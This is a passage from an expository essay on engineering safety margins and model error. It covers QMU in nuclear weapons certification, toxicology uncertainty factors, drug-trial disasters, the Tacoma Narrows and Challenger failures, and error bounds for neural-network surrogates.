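Subtracting the uncertainty *U* of 10 mJ from the 30 mJ between the nominal value and the threshold leaves a margin *M* of 20 mJ, so *M*/*U* is 2. Some definitions, including the National Research Council's, leave out this subtraction. The margin for the same spark and engine is then 30 mJ, and *M*/*U* is 3. The second ratio is always higher by one, so an engineer told only that *M*/*U* is 2 cannot tell whether the threshold is two or three units of *U* below the nominal value.

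She also needs to know what *U* stands for. If it is an absolute bound, so that the spark is never weaker than 40 mJ, any positive margin in the JASON sense is enough. If *U* is the standard deviation of a Gaussian (normal) distribution, the spark sometimes falls short by more than *U*, and the ratio works like the reliability index β. Some distributions have much heavier tails. The Lorentzian, for example, has a bell shape like the Gaussian, but its tails shrink so slowly that it has no standard deviation. If *U* is its scale, half of all values lie within *U* of the centre, and the probability of falling short by more than *k* units of *U* is

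1/2 − arctan(*k*)/π

| Distance from nominal value to threshold | *M*/*U* with *U* subtracted from *M* | *M*/*U* without subtraction | Failures, Gaussian | Failures, Lorentzian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 *U* | 0 | 1 | 16% | 25% |
| 2 *U* | 1 | 2 | 2.3% | 15% |
| 3 *U* | 2 | 3 | 0.13% | 10% |
| 6 *U* | 5 | 6 | 1 in a billion | 5% |

With a JASON ratio of 2, the fuel fails to ignite about once in 740 sparks under the Gaussian and about once in 10 under the Lorentzian. Reducing the Lorentzian rate to 0.13 percent would require a threshold about 236 units of *U* below the nominal value.

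The Lorentzian is extreme, but heavy tails are common. Eardley and colleagues describe the long tail in everyday life as the chance that something is "broken". If one spark plug in 100 is dead and the rest follow the Gaussian, about 1.1 percent of cylinders will fail to fire on a given attempt, and widening the margin for the working plugs will hardly reduce that rate.

The acceptable ratio also depends on the use. Eardley and colleagues consider 99.8 percent assurance more than a weapons system requires but probably too little for an engine. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, each cylinder of an ordinary car engine fires 25 times a second, so one failure in 740 firings would mean a misfire about every 30 seconds.

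Engineers can also combine uncertainties in different ways. In an example from the National Research Council, a detonator needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The Council adds the two uncertainties to get *U* = 15 volts, then divides the 50-volt margin by *U* to get a ratio of 3.3. Subtracting *U* from the margin first would give 35/15, or 2.3. If the two uncertainties were independent standard deviations, an engineer would combine them as √(10² + 5²) = 11.2 volts, which gives a ratio of 4.5.

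*Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of a National Research Council review, found that the laboratories had not agreed whether *U* meant one standard deviation or two. Without the subtraction, and if the distribution is Gaussian, a ratio of 2 implies a failure probability of about 1 in 44 in the first case and 1 in 32,000 in the second. *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties*, a Sandia National Laboratories report by Diegert, Klenke and colleagues (2007), notes that a ratio above 1 means a reliability of essentially 100 percent if *U* bounds what engineers do not know, but a ratio of 1 means only 84 percent if *U* is the standard deviation of random scatter.

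### What the two reviews found wanting

The National Research Council's *Evaluation of QMU Methodology* (2009) calls the framework "sound and valuable", and Eardley and colleagues call it highly promising though unfinished. They found that the ratio was between 2 and 10 for most of the failure modes the laboratories had studied. Using the framework, engineers identified one component with an unsatisfactory ratio as the weakest known step and changed the design, accepting a slightly lower ratio elsewhere in the system.

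The method covered only the steps, or gates, on its list. Eardley and colleagues urged the laboratories to set up a formal process to find every cliff, and noted that the method does not rule out a failure mode that everyone has missed. The National Research Council later judged the list still incomplete. The gates also affect each other. A system that barely passes one gate may reach the next in worse condition, and an engineer who records only "passed" loses that information.

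Eardley and colleagues did not want worries about unknown failure modes to stall the work. They thought such worries count against every approach short of new nuclear tests, and that designers already understood nearly everything about the weapons qualitatively. Those are reasonable grounds for continuing, but they do not show that the list of failure modes is complete, and designers with a qualitative understanding may still be wrong about where a cliff is.

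They also suggested counting the past tests whose results surprised the people who planned them, to measure how often experts are wrong. They put the number at about 24 out of 1,200, or 2 percent, based on informal conversations. They think this probably overstates the risk for current weapons, which engineers have tested and analysed more carefully than older ones. Even so, 2 percent is about 15 times the failure rate that a JASON ratio of 2 implies under a Gaussian distribution. If the true rate of surprises is anywhere near 2 percent, the chance that the analysis is wrong matters more than the scatter it calculates.

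Another criticism was that *U* mixed different kinds of uncertainty. A single *U* cannot distinguish between the two weapon stockpiles described earlier, one in which a random tenth of the weapons are duds and another with a one in ten chance that none of them work. In a similar example, the National Research Council notes that a second device helps only if the flaws are random, in which case it raises the chance that at least one works from 90 to 99 percent.

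The reviewers doubted the estimates of *U*. Eardley and colleagues observed that uncertainties are harder to quantify than margins, and that it is harder still to establish how reliable each uncertainty estimate is. They thought experts could usually say whether a range corresponds to 65, 90 or 99 percent confidence. The National Research Council was more sceptical of the bounds the laboratories used. The real distribution might have tails, the analysts might be unable to show that *U* covers all of it, and the methods for estimating *U* contain approximations.

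The laboratories accepted the last point and therefore looked for ratios well above 1 (without the subtraction). In effect, they applied a safety factor to the uncertainty. Like the factor of 1.5 for aircraft, it may be large enough, but no calculation establishes how large it has to be.

### Wallstrom's probabilistic version

In *Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties*, a presentation from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Wallstrom (2011) restates the method in terms of probability. The analyst gives each critical quantity a full probability distribution instead of a single uncertainty *U*. The system works if every quantity falls within its acceptable range, or "gate". The analyst then reports the probability that the whole system works, called its reliability, instead of a verdict of "confidence" or "no confidence".

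If every uncertainty has a strict bound, the two versions agree. The reliability is 1 exactly when the ordinary method gives confidence, which in Wallstrom's notation means that *M*/*U*, without the subtraction, exceeds 1 at every gate. With unbounded distributions, the two versions can disagree badly, and Wallstrom gives an example in each direction.

In one example, a system has four gates, and at each one a Gaussian quantity must stay between a lower and an upper limit. If an analyst using the ordinary method sets *U* at two standard deviations, and each margin is barely larger than *U*, the analyst can report confidence in the system. But each quantity stays within its limits with a probability of about 0.954, so the system's reliability is only 0.954<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.83.

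The other example has one gate, and the uncertainty in its quantity is the sum of four independent Gaussian uncertainties. If each has a standard deviation of 1, an analyst who takes two standard deviations for each and adds them gets *U* = 8. If the margin is 7.9, it is smaller than *U*, so she reports no confidence. But she has stacked pessimistic values, as Appendix K does for reactors. The combined standard deviation is √4 = 2, so the margin is almost four standard deviations and the reliability is 0.9999.

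Wallstrom's version corrects both mistakes by accounting for the number of gates and for the way independent errors combine. One objection is that nobody knows the distributions it requires. Wallstrom replies that every method assigns probabilities to the tails, at least implicitly, and that cutting a distribution off at *U* sets them to zero, the most optimistic value possible. Wallstrom suggests trying many distributions. This shows the decision-maker how much the result depends on the choice, but the results may be as far apart as the 0.13 and 10 percent in the spark example.

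Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz (2008), in *Rigorous Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification and Certification through Concentration-of-Measure Inequalities*, avoid choosing distributions. They assume only that the inputs are independent and stay within known ranges. For each input, the analyst finds the largest change *D<sub>i</sub>* in the output that it can cause on its own. If the model is exact, then

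failure probability ≤ exp(−2*M*²/*U*²), with *U* = √(*D*<sub>1</sub>² + *D*<sub>2</sub>² + …)

Here *M* is the distance from the average output to the threshold. A ratio of 1.86 guarantees a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000, whatever the shapes of the distributions.

This guarantee can require more margin than the system could ever use. Suppose three inputs can each change the output by 10 units and their effects add up. The output can then vary by 30 units, or 15 either side of the middle. If the average is in the middle, a margin of just over 15 rules out failure, but the formula requires about 28 for a failure probability of 1 in 200. *On the application of McDiarmid's inequality to complex systems* (Wallstrom, 2013) shows that for this probability the formula can improve on the absolute bound only when more than about ten inputs matter roughly equally. In the computer models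 Wallstrom had examined, the effective number of inputs was often three or four. For such systems the original method needs less margin, provided that the bounds are real and engineers can build a system that survives the worst case.

### Putting model error into the uncertainty

The guarantee above assumes an exact model. For an inexact one, Lucas and colleagues add a second term to *U* that measures how much the difference between the real system and the model can vary. They also reduce the margin if the real system performs worse than the model on average. To measure these differences, engineers have to run the real system and the model with the same inputs, and repeat the experiments to reveal the effect of inputs that the model leaves out. With a good model, they need far fewer experiments than without one, but they still need some.

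The weapons laboratories could not do this for the complete system. According to the National Research Council, they had concentrated on varying the inputs of their codes and seeing how the outputs changed. Like the 59 runs of a reactor code, this samples the code's predictions, and the Council noted that analysts often tacitly assumed that an imperfect code could still calculate its sensitivities correctly. Where the physics was poorly understood, the laboratories set adjustable parameters, or "knobs", to match old tests. Like O'Hagan's fitted constant, a knob can match the old data and still be wrong for a different device.

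Old tests also provide little information about the cliffs. The National Research Council reports that engineers rarely ran them near the thresholds of performance. Every margin depends on a predicted threshold, so the codes have the least test data to support them in the region that determines *M*.

Suppose that *U* = 10 mJ for the engine covers only the scatter in the spark, and that the ignition model omits the turbulence of the fuel. The model predicts a threshold of 20 mJ, but the true threshold is 45 mJ. The engineer still calculates a JASON ratio of 2 and expects 0.13 percent of sparks to fail, but 31 percent actually do. If she had allowed 25 mJ for error in the threshold, *U* would have been 35 mJ and the margin 50 − 35 − 20 = −5 mJ. She would have seen from the negative margin that the spark might be too weak. She could discover that she needs this allowance by running the engine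 on weaker and weaker sparks until it misfired. If she could not run the engine, she would have to use experiments on parts of it and her judgement.

A low ratio can be a sign of a more careful analysis. The National Research Council warns that including more uncertain parameters will almost certainly widen the calculated distribution. If two teams study the same system, the team that leaves out more of these parameters may report the higher *M*/*U*. The Council finds the ratio most useful for following one weapon as it ages, since an error that stays constant matters less when engineers look only at the change.

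In the Sandia white paper *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (2006), Pilch, Trucano and Helton object that a ratio hides how *U* was put together. They prefer to give decision-makers a best estimate plus uncertainty, with random variation kept separate from lack of knowledge. They also say that quantified uncertainty is not a strict substitute for safety factors or backup systems. When searching for cliffs, they advise analysts to widen the input ranges beyond what the evidence justifies. Wider ranges can reveal a cliff in the model, but not one that depends on physics the model omits.

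The National Research Council accepted that engineers could in principle certify a new weapon without a nuclear test if its design was sufficiently "close" to tested designs. It asked the laboratories to find ways to quantify closeness. This closeness is necessary because *M*/*U* measures how safe the real system is only if *U* includes model error, and for an untested system, engineers have less evidence about model error than about any other part of *U*.

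## Conditions under which a margin makes up for model error

An extra allowance of 25 mJ would have warned the engine's designer that her spark might be too weak. But no safety factor would have strengthened the brace that a model wrongly showed carrying no force. A margin makes up for model error only if five conditions hold:

1. There is a measurable quantity with a limit. Without a limit, there is nothing to measure a margin from. Regulators often assume that a chemical that causes cancer has no harmless dose, which leaves them no limit to stay below.
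2. Moving away from the limit always makes failure less likely. Otherwise a larger margin can increase the danger. Some chemicals that interfere with hormones may have effects at low doses that they do not have at higher ones.
3. The size of the model's error is known or bounded on the inputs that will occur. The margin has to be larger than the error. Animals tolerated 100 times the human dose of the drug fialuridine, but five patients died after taking it for longer than the earlier tests had lasted.
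4. The failure mechanism is the one modelled. Strength against one mechanism may be useless against another. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in a wind whose steady push it could easily resist.
5. The error does not grow because someone or something selects for it. A margin that covers typical errors can be too small for the cases people choose. NASA once defended a time limit for turbine blades by citing the one long-running turbine that had not cracked.

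When a condition fails, an engineer can sometimes restore it by testing. If she can't, she has to rely on redundancy, inspection or restrictions on use.

### Uncertainty factors in toxicology

Toxicologists can't give people increasing doses of a pesticide until someone falls ill, so they test rats instead and apply a margin to the results. The dose is easy to measure, in milligrams of the substance per kilogram of body weight per day. The limit is the dose below which the body can compensate for the damage.

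The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses this method to set a reference dose, a daily amount that people can probably take for a lifetime without appreciable harm. According to EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), assessors start from the no-effect dose, the highest dose in the animal experiment that caused no significant harm. They divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. They divide by a further 10 if the study was short, and by 10 again if even the lowest dose did harm. They can also adjust the total divisor by a modifying factor that reflects their judgement of the data.

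In EPA's invented example, rats receive 1, 5 or 25 milligrams per kilogram every day for 90 days. At 25, they gain 20 percent less weight than untreated rats and develop fatty livers. At 5, the changes are too slight to count as harm, so 5 is the no-effect dose. The assessors apply three factors of 10, for the species difference, sensitive people and the short study. They use a modifying factor of 0.8 because the study was large, with 250 animals at each dose:

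5 / (10 × 10 × 10 × 0.8) = 0.006 milligrams per kilogram per day

For an adult who weighs 70 kg, the reference dose is about 0.4 milligrams a day. A person who takes in 0.01 milligrams per kilogram exceeds it, but that intake is still 500 times smaller than the dose the rats tolerated. EPA treats this as a reason to examine the case closely, not as proof of harm.

If the experimenters had tested only the highest dose, the assessors would have started from 25, added the fourth factor of 10 and arrived at 0.003. Having less information makes the result more cautious in this case, but using too few animals can make it less cautious. Suppose a dose harms 5 percent of rats. A group of 10 rats has a 60 percent chance of showing no harm (0.95<sup>10</sup> = 0.60), and the assessors may then treat the dose as harmless. With 250 rats, this would almost never happen. According to the National Academies'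 *Review of EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) Process* (2014), assessors now prefer to fit a curve to all the results and start from the dose that produces a chosen small effect, because this uses more of the data.

Like the aircraft factor of 1.5, the factors of 10 came before the evidence for them. EPA calls the original choice "rather arbitrary" but says later analysis supports it. The agency also renamed the "safety factor" an "uncertainty factor", because the old name suggested there was no risk below the reference dose. But *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered in chemical risk assessment* (2023) reports that US agencies still typically treat the reference dose as a bright line, with zero risk below it.

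Dividing a dose by a safety factor gives a safe dose only if there is a threshold below which the substance does no harm. EPA assumes that a few molecular events in a single cell can start a cancer, so in theory any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk. Dividing the dose by 100 reduces that risk but does not eliminate it. Assessors therefore estimate the cancer risk per unit of dose, and regulators decide how much risk to accept. Reliability-based design similarly replaces a safety factor with a target probability of failure. If nobody can estimate a substance's risk, regulators can still restrict its use.

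### When less may not be safer

Clausen and Cantwell point out that the reference dose also relies on the assumption that a smaller dose is never more likely to cause harm than a larger one. Without this assumption, assessors could not conclude that every dose below the reference dose is at least as safe.

Toxicologists dispute this assumption for endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. The body responds to very small amounts of a hormone, and a chemical that imitates one may have an effect at a low dose that disappears or reverses at a higher one. *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)* (Zoeller and Vandenberg, 2015) says that hundreds of studies have reported such responses. *Health Risk Assessment of Dietary Chemical Exposures* describes how bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, changed the behaviour of mice at low doses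 but not at higher ones.

*A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* (2009) describes an experiment on how DEHP, a chemical that makes plastic flexible, affects an oestrogen-producing enzyme in the brains of newborn male rats. A high dose increased the enzyme's activity, and a dose 100 times lower seemed to have no effect. Most experimenters would have stopped there, but the researchers tested lower doses and found that one thirty-seventh of the apparent no-effect dose reduced the enzyme's activity.

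If the apparent no-effect dose is 37 units, the high dose is 3,700 and the dose with the opposite effect is 1. The usual factor of 100 would give a reference dose of 0.37 units, which is below the dose with the opposite effect by a factor of only 2.7, and the high-dose results give no reason to expect that 0.37 is low enough. The factor of 100 was meant to cover differences between rats and people, but a factor of 37 is needed just to get down to the dose that had the opposite effect in rats.

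However, a change in an enzyme is not necessarily harmful. *Implications of Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals for Human Health*, a June 2026 review, describes the question as open. Some toxicologists argue that the evidence for consistent low-dose effects is too weak to apply to all endocrine disruptors, and that each chemical needs its own assessment. This seems right, but it means assessors can't take the assumption for granted either. They have to test it at doses near those people receive, and a larger uncertainty factor can't replace those tests.

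Engineers face a simpler version of this problem when a quantity has both an upper and a lower limit, like the pressure in a reactor's containment building. Moving the pressure away from one limit brings it closer to the other, so engineers check both.

### Errors outside the tested range

*TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that researchers tested fialuridine, a treatment for hepatitis B, on mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and woodchucks, and that doses 100 times the human dose caused no toxic reaction. They then treated 43 patients for two or four weeks and at first found no liver damage. In the next trial, a patient's liver failed in the thirteenth week. The researchers stopped the trial, but seven more patients fell seriously ill. Five of them died, and two survived after liver transplants.

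In later experiments, woodchucks given the drug for longer began to lose weight and show similar damage from the twelfth week. The earlier animal tests could therefore have revealed the danger if they had lasted long enough. The margin was a factor of 100 in dose, but the error depended on the length of treatment. Without longer tests, the researchers could have limited treatment to four weeks, for which they had some evidence.

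Wider testing does not always justify a smaller margin. Clausen and Cantwell note that if toxicologists learn that people are much more sensitive to a substance than rats are, they may need a factor larger than the usual 10. The toxicologists are then less uncertain about the error, but they have learned that it is large.

The antibody TGN1412, developed to treat immune diseases and a form of leukaemia, shows how big such an error can be. Monkeys tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram a week for four weeks. In 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy volunteers 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a dose 500 times smaller. The usual safety factor of 100 would have allowed five times as much. Within minutes, the volunteers' immune systems began to overreact, and all six went into intensive care with multiple organ failure.

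Later research found a likely reason. The antibody activates immune cells by binding to a receptor called CD28. *Immune‐related adverse events of antibody‐based biological medicines in cancer therapy* reports that one type of human immune cell carries large amounts of this receptor, but the same cells in the monkeys do not. The monkeys largely lacked the mechanism that injured the volunteers, so the trial failed the fourth condition as well as the third. A small enough dose would still have been harmless to people, but the researchers could not have worked out how small from the dose that monkeys tolerated.

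After the accident, a British expert group recommended a restriction that researchers can apply without knowing the size of the error. In trials of this kind, they should give the first dose to one person and wait for any reaction before treating anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. In the TGN1412 trial, the first volunteer was already reacting when the sixth received the drug, so waiting would have spared most of the volunteers. Waiting would have done little for the fialuridine patients unless it had lasted more than 12 weeks.

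### A margin against the wrong failure

A beam needs a separate safety factor for each way it can fail. Dr. Drang explains in *Factors of safety* (2025) that a beam can bend permanently, twist sideways, buckle in one spot or break at a connection. If the engineer overlooks one of these failures, the beam may have a factor of 3 against the others and still fail under its ordinary load.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in Washington State in July 1940. Its engineers had designed it to resist the push of a 120 mph wind, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. It collapsed four months later in a wind of about 42 mph. The push of a steady wind grows roughly with the square of its speed, so the push when the bridge collapsed was about (42/120)<sup>2</sup> = 0.12 times the design value. The bridge therefore had roughly an eightfold margin against steady push, the only effect of wind its designers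 had considered important.

The state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, first proposed stiffening the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge with trusses 25 feet deep. To save money, the state adopted a design by Leon Moisseiff with girders only 8 feet deep (Griggs, 2022, *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*). According to the theory of the time, the weight of the deck and the tension in the cables would keep a long bridge stiff enough. When the finished deck began to bounce in the wind, a newspaper reported Eldridge's reassurance that the design could accommodate a four-foot bounce "with a large factor of safety", because the middle of the bridge could rise and fall by 10 feet or more as the temperature changed.

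Eldridge compared the bounce with a slow movement that takes no energy from the wind. On the day of the collapse, the deck started to twist, which changed the flow of air around it, and the changed flow twisted it further. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) distinguishes this from resonance, the explanation in many physics textbooks, because the effect keeps growing as the wind gets faster. Engineers still argue about the details, but stronger steel would only have let the deck twist further before it broke, whereas a stiffer deck or one of a different shape might not have started twisting at all. The federal investigators found that the bridge could safely resist static forces, and that the usual criteria for these "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces" (conclusions reprinted in a second article by Griggs, 2022).

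Wind had destroyed several lighter suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. An engineering professor pointed this out four months after the collapse and wrote that the profession had forgotten it. Since then, engineers have tested models of new bridges in wind tunnels, and the US government requires such tests for bridges built with federal money, according to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*. A wind tunnel can reveal a kind of motion that the designer's equations leave out. Old accident reports can reveal mechanisms that nobody has thought to test, and reading them takes little effort and would have helped here.

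### The O-rings and the factor of three

The Space Shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. The Shuttle *Challenger* was lost in January 1986 after a joint leaked. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, engineers had cut into a ring and found that it did not fail until the cut was one radius deep. NASA officials concluded that the rings had a safety factor of three.

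Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, called this a strange use of the term in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He gave the example of a bridge designed to carry a certain load without any damage. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, rather than a safety factor of three, because the design did not allow for cracks. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, so any erosion meant that something was happening that the designers had not understood.

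If a ring seals the joint until the erosion is one radius deep, a designer could accept some erosion and keep a margin against that depth. Feynman's argument allows this only if she understands what causes the erosion and how bad it can get. On the Shuttle, erosion varied from flight to flight and joint to joint, and nobody knew why, so erosion of one-third of the radius on one flight did not show how deep it could be on the next.

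NASA had a mathematical model of the ring erosion, but its engineers had fitted it to data on a similar material, and some data points were twice as high as the curve. If the model predicts erosion of one-third of a radius and the true value is twice that, the safety factor falls from three to 1.5, even with no other error. The force of the gas was also unpredictable, because it depended on holes that formed in the joint's putty. And gas had sometimes blown past rings, which suggested that a ring could fail with little or no erosion. If so, erosion depth was the wrong quantity to measure, and no margin on it would have been enough.

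Inspection can sometimes make damage acceptable. When turbine blades in the Shuttle's main engines began to crack, NASA proposed to inspect every blade between flights and replace any that had cracked. Feynman conceded that this might work if cracks always grow too slowly to break a blade within one mission. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades without a blade breaking, which is encouraging but not much evidence.

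Another remedy is a backup that works whatever has gone wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing calculation that a new ship cannot sink, and a cost-benefit analysis showing that lifeboats would be far too expensive for the lives they are likely to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. The *Titanic* could stay afloat with four of its sixteen compartments flooded, and it carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Extending that margin to a fifth compartment would have relied on the same theory of how the ship might flood. Lifeboats work even if that theory is wrong, provided there are enough of them and they are ready in time.

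### Errors that selection makes common

Suppose a formula calculates the stress in 1,000 possible brackets, and the true stress in each is about 200 newtons per square millimetre. The formula is within 5 percent for 990 of them but gives only 100 for the other ten. Multiplying the calculated stress by 1.5 more than covers the error in the 990, and an engineer who picks a bracket at random has a 99 percent chance of getting one of those.

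But an engineer does not pick a bracket at random. If she chooses the one with the lowest calculated stress, she is certain to get one of the ten bad ones, and her factor raises its calculated stress only to 150, well short of the true 200. The formula is no worse than before, and she has not tried to exploit its errors, but she picks a bad bracket because the formula underestimates its stress. A computer program that searches for the best design would have the same effect.

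People can also make a margin look adequate by choosing favorable evidence. The original rule for the Shuttle's engines required two samples to run without failure for twice the permitted time. Then cracks appeared in one set of turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. When challenged that this abandoned the factor of 2, defenders of the limit replied that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking. Half of that is 1,900 seconds, so the limit seemed more cautious than a factor of 2 required.

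Feynman pointed out that two other turbines had run for at least as long and had 17 cracked blades between them. About two-thirds of the blade sets tested beyond 1,375 seconds had cracks, and in recent tests some had cracked after only 1,150 seconds. The 1,375-second limit had a safety factor of 3,800 / 1,375 = 2.8 relative to the best turbine, but only 1,150 / 1,375 = 0.84 relative to the earliest crack. Feynman argued that, in the spirit of the original rule, NASA should have allowed half the life of the shortest-lived samples, or 575 seconds.

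The usual remedy is to test the item after choosing it, as Price and colleagues did when they ran their accurate model on the chosen beam. One strain measurement on the chosen bracket would expose the error. The test has to be independent of the formula, and the engineer has to accept the result. If she keeps trying brackets until one passes, she also selects for errors in the test.

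## Margins for neural surrogates that predict a physical quantity

An engineer can apply a margin to a neural network's prediction much as she would to a formula's if the network predicts a quantity with a limit, such as a force, a temperature or a distance. Predicting such a quantity meets the first of the five conditions for a margin to compensate for model error. She must still bound the network's error and ensure that nobody selects the cases where it is largest.

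### A robot arm and a moving obstacle

*Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) sets such a margin for a simulated robot arm that has to move a can. A neural network trained on demonstrations steers the arm in movements of a fifth of a second. The demonstrations contained no obstacle, so the network does not react to a cylinder that sweeps across the arm's path. The controller leaves the network unchanged and draws eight possible movements from it, predicts where the hand and the cylinder will be during each, and discards any movement that might bring them too close. A second network, the critic, ranks the remaining movements by how likely they are to complete the task.

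A movement passes if, at every step,

predicted clearance − δ − *q* ≥ 0

where δ allows for error in the predicted position of the hand and *q* for error in the forecast position of the obstacle. If the hand is within 2 cm of its predicted position and the obstacle within 3 cm of its own, the true clearance is at most 5 cm smaller than predicted. A predicted clearance of 7 cm therefore leaves at least 2 cm, and the movement passes. With a predicted clearance of 4 cm, the result is −1 cm, and the controller discards the movement even though the hand would probably have missed. (The 2 cm is the value of δ in the can task, and the 3 cm is invented. In some tests the controller subtracts a third term, which limits how quickly the hand may approach the obstacle.)

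This method's calibration covers only *q*, the forecast error. Moroncelli and Roveda prove that the chance of a violation during one attempt at the task is at most ε, the failure rate chosen for the calibration, plus the chance that the hand's error uses up the remaining clearance. After a certified movement, only an error larger than δ can do this, and the calibration does not limit how often such errors happen. In a second task, fitting a nut onto a peg, they set δ to 3 cm because 95 percent of the measured prediction errors were smaller.

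The two errors are treated differently because the obstacle in these tests does not react to the arm. Recordings of the obstacle's motion are therefore equally valid for every controller, and one calibration is enough. The hand's error depends on how the controller moves the arm, so an error rate measured with one controller may not hold for another. If the obstacle were a person who reacted to the arm, a single calibration would no longer be justified for the obstacle either.

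The margin worked well in simulation. Under five different constraints on the can task, the network alone broke the constraint in up to 73.5 percent of attempts, while the certified controller did so in at most 0.5 percent. In the nut task, violations occurred only in attempts where the controller had used an uncertified fallback because no movement passed certification. None occurred in the 554 attempts made up entirely of certified movements, so the true violation rate for attempts like these is below about 0.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

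### A worst-case bound

The strongest possible error bound would hold for every input. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, derive one from the Lipschitz constant *L*, the steepest rate at which the true quantity can change as the inputs change. If the network's output can't change faster than *L* either, and the two agree at a training case to within the measurement error, then

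error ≤ 2*L* × distance to the nearest training case + measurement error

Suppose a network predicts the force in the hanger from the water level in the tank. The tank's base is 4 square metres, so each metre of water adds about 40 kN, and the measurement error is 1 kN. At a water level 0.1 m from the nearest training case, the prediction is off by at most 2 × 40 × 0.1 + 1 = 9 kN. At 0.5 m, the bound is 41 kN. The engineer therefore needs a larger margin at water levels farther from the training data.

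One *L* in the 2*L* limits how fast the network's prediction can change, and she can enforce it by limiting the network's weights during training. The other is an assumption about how fast the true force can change, which depends on the tank. Suppose the tank widens to 8 square metres above the highest level in her data, so that each metre of water there adds 80 kN. Half a metre above that level, the prediction can be wrong by (80 + 40) × 0.5 + 1 = 61 kN, while her formula still gives 41 kN. Ataei and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee needs a valid *L*, and that in practice they estimate it from the training data. The estimate is least reliable far from the data, where the bound matters most.

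The simple formula is also very conservative, so they tighten it by building the network in two parts. The first part has a controlled slope, and the second consists of splines, which are smooth curves with reference points taken from the training data, where the actual error is known. The bound is the first part's error multiplied by the slope of the splines, plus the splines' error. An earlier method from the same research programme also gave worst-case bounds, but in one comparison the true value fell outside them in up to 8.2 percent of test cases. A valid worst-case bound is never exceeded, so at least one of the earlier method's assumptions must have failed. The new method eliminated those violations.

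Formal verification tools can prove that a trained neural network's output stays within a certain range for all inputs in some region. This is useful for knowing what the network will do, but it does not show how far the output is from the true force.

### Conformal calibration

An engineer who doesn't know *L* can measure the network's errors on cases she kept out of its training. Conformal calibration turns these errors into a bound, *q*, for the next case. She sorts the *n* errors from smallest to largest, chooses an acceptable failure rate ε, and sets *q* to the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 99 cases and ε = 0.05, *q* is the 95th smallest error, say 3 cm.

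The reasoning does not depend on the shape of the error distribution. If the next case comes from the same mix as the original 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the original errors.

With 19 cases, the conformal rule selects the largest error. The reactor analyst needed 59 runs because she wanted to be 95 percent confident in the specific bound she computed. The conformal guarantee holds only on average over the sets of cases the engineer might have collected, so an unlucky set of 19 can give a bound that fails much more than 5 percent of the time. But the engineer's errors include model error because they come from comparing predictions with what happened, while the analyst's 59 runs don't include it.

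Moroncelli and Roveda apply the rule to whole attempts. An attempt at the can task lasts up to 300 steps, and a failure rate of 5 percent per step would allow 15 failures in an attempt of that length. They therefore score each recorded attempt by its largest forecast error, adjusted for how far ahead the forecast looks, and calibrate on those scores. The resulting *q* has probability 1 − ε of covering every step of a new attempt.

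The new case has to be exchangeable with the old ones, which means that the cases could have come in any order with equal probability. One cylinder in the can task completes its sweep every 5 seconds, while a faster one takes 2.5 seconds and travels slightly further. The faster cylinder's peak acceleration is about 4.8 times as high, so a forecast that assumes constant speed can be wrong by nearly five times as much. An engineer who calibrated *q* on the slow cylinder would have far too small a margin for the fast one, and she could not tell this from her calibration data.

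### A tolerated share of violations

Sometimes a user can accept large errors if they are rare. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) pairs an accurate model that is hard to interpret, here a random forest of 1,500 decision trees, with a single decision tree that people can read. The goal is to use the single tree wherever it does nearly as well. A small classifier, the gate, selects which model to run for each input.

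The user sets a tolerance τ for the extra error from using the single tree, and the maximum share α of inputs routed to the tree that may exceed it. Uddin and colleagues then test the gate on held-out cases and choose the least strict setting that meets this target with 90 percent confidence. For example, if a setting sends 100 held-out cases to the tree and 14 exceed τ, the upper confidence limit on the share exceeding τ is just under 20 percent, so the setting passes for α = 0.2, but it would fail if 15 exceeded τ.

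The method was tested on 35 datasets in which the models predict how accurate a neural network will be after training with given settings. With α = 0.2 and a tolerance of 2 points, the gate sent 66 percent of inputs to the tree, and 12 percent of those exceeded the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, it sent 24 percent. When the tree had to beat the forest by one point, only 16 percent of inputs qualified. To meet the 20 percent target, the gate would have had to pass those inputs at 21 times the rate of the others, which it couldn't do, so the method sent nothing to the tree. The share of inputs sent to the tree that exceeded the tolerance was above the 20 percent target in 8 of 66 combinations of dataset and tolerance, roughly as often as 90 percent confidence allows.

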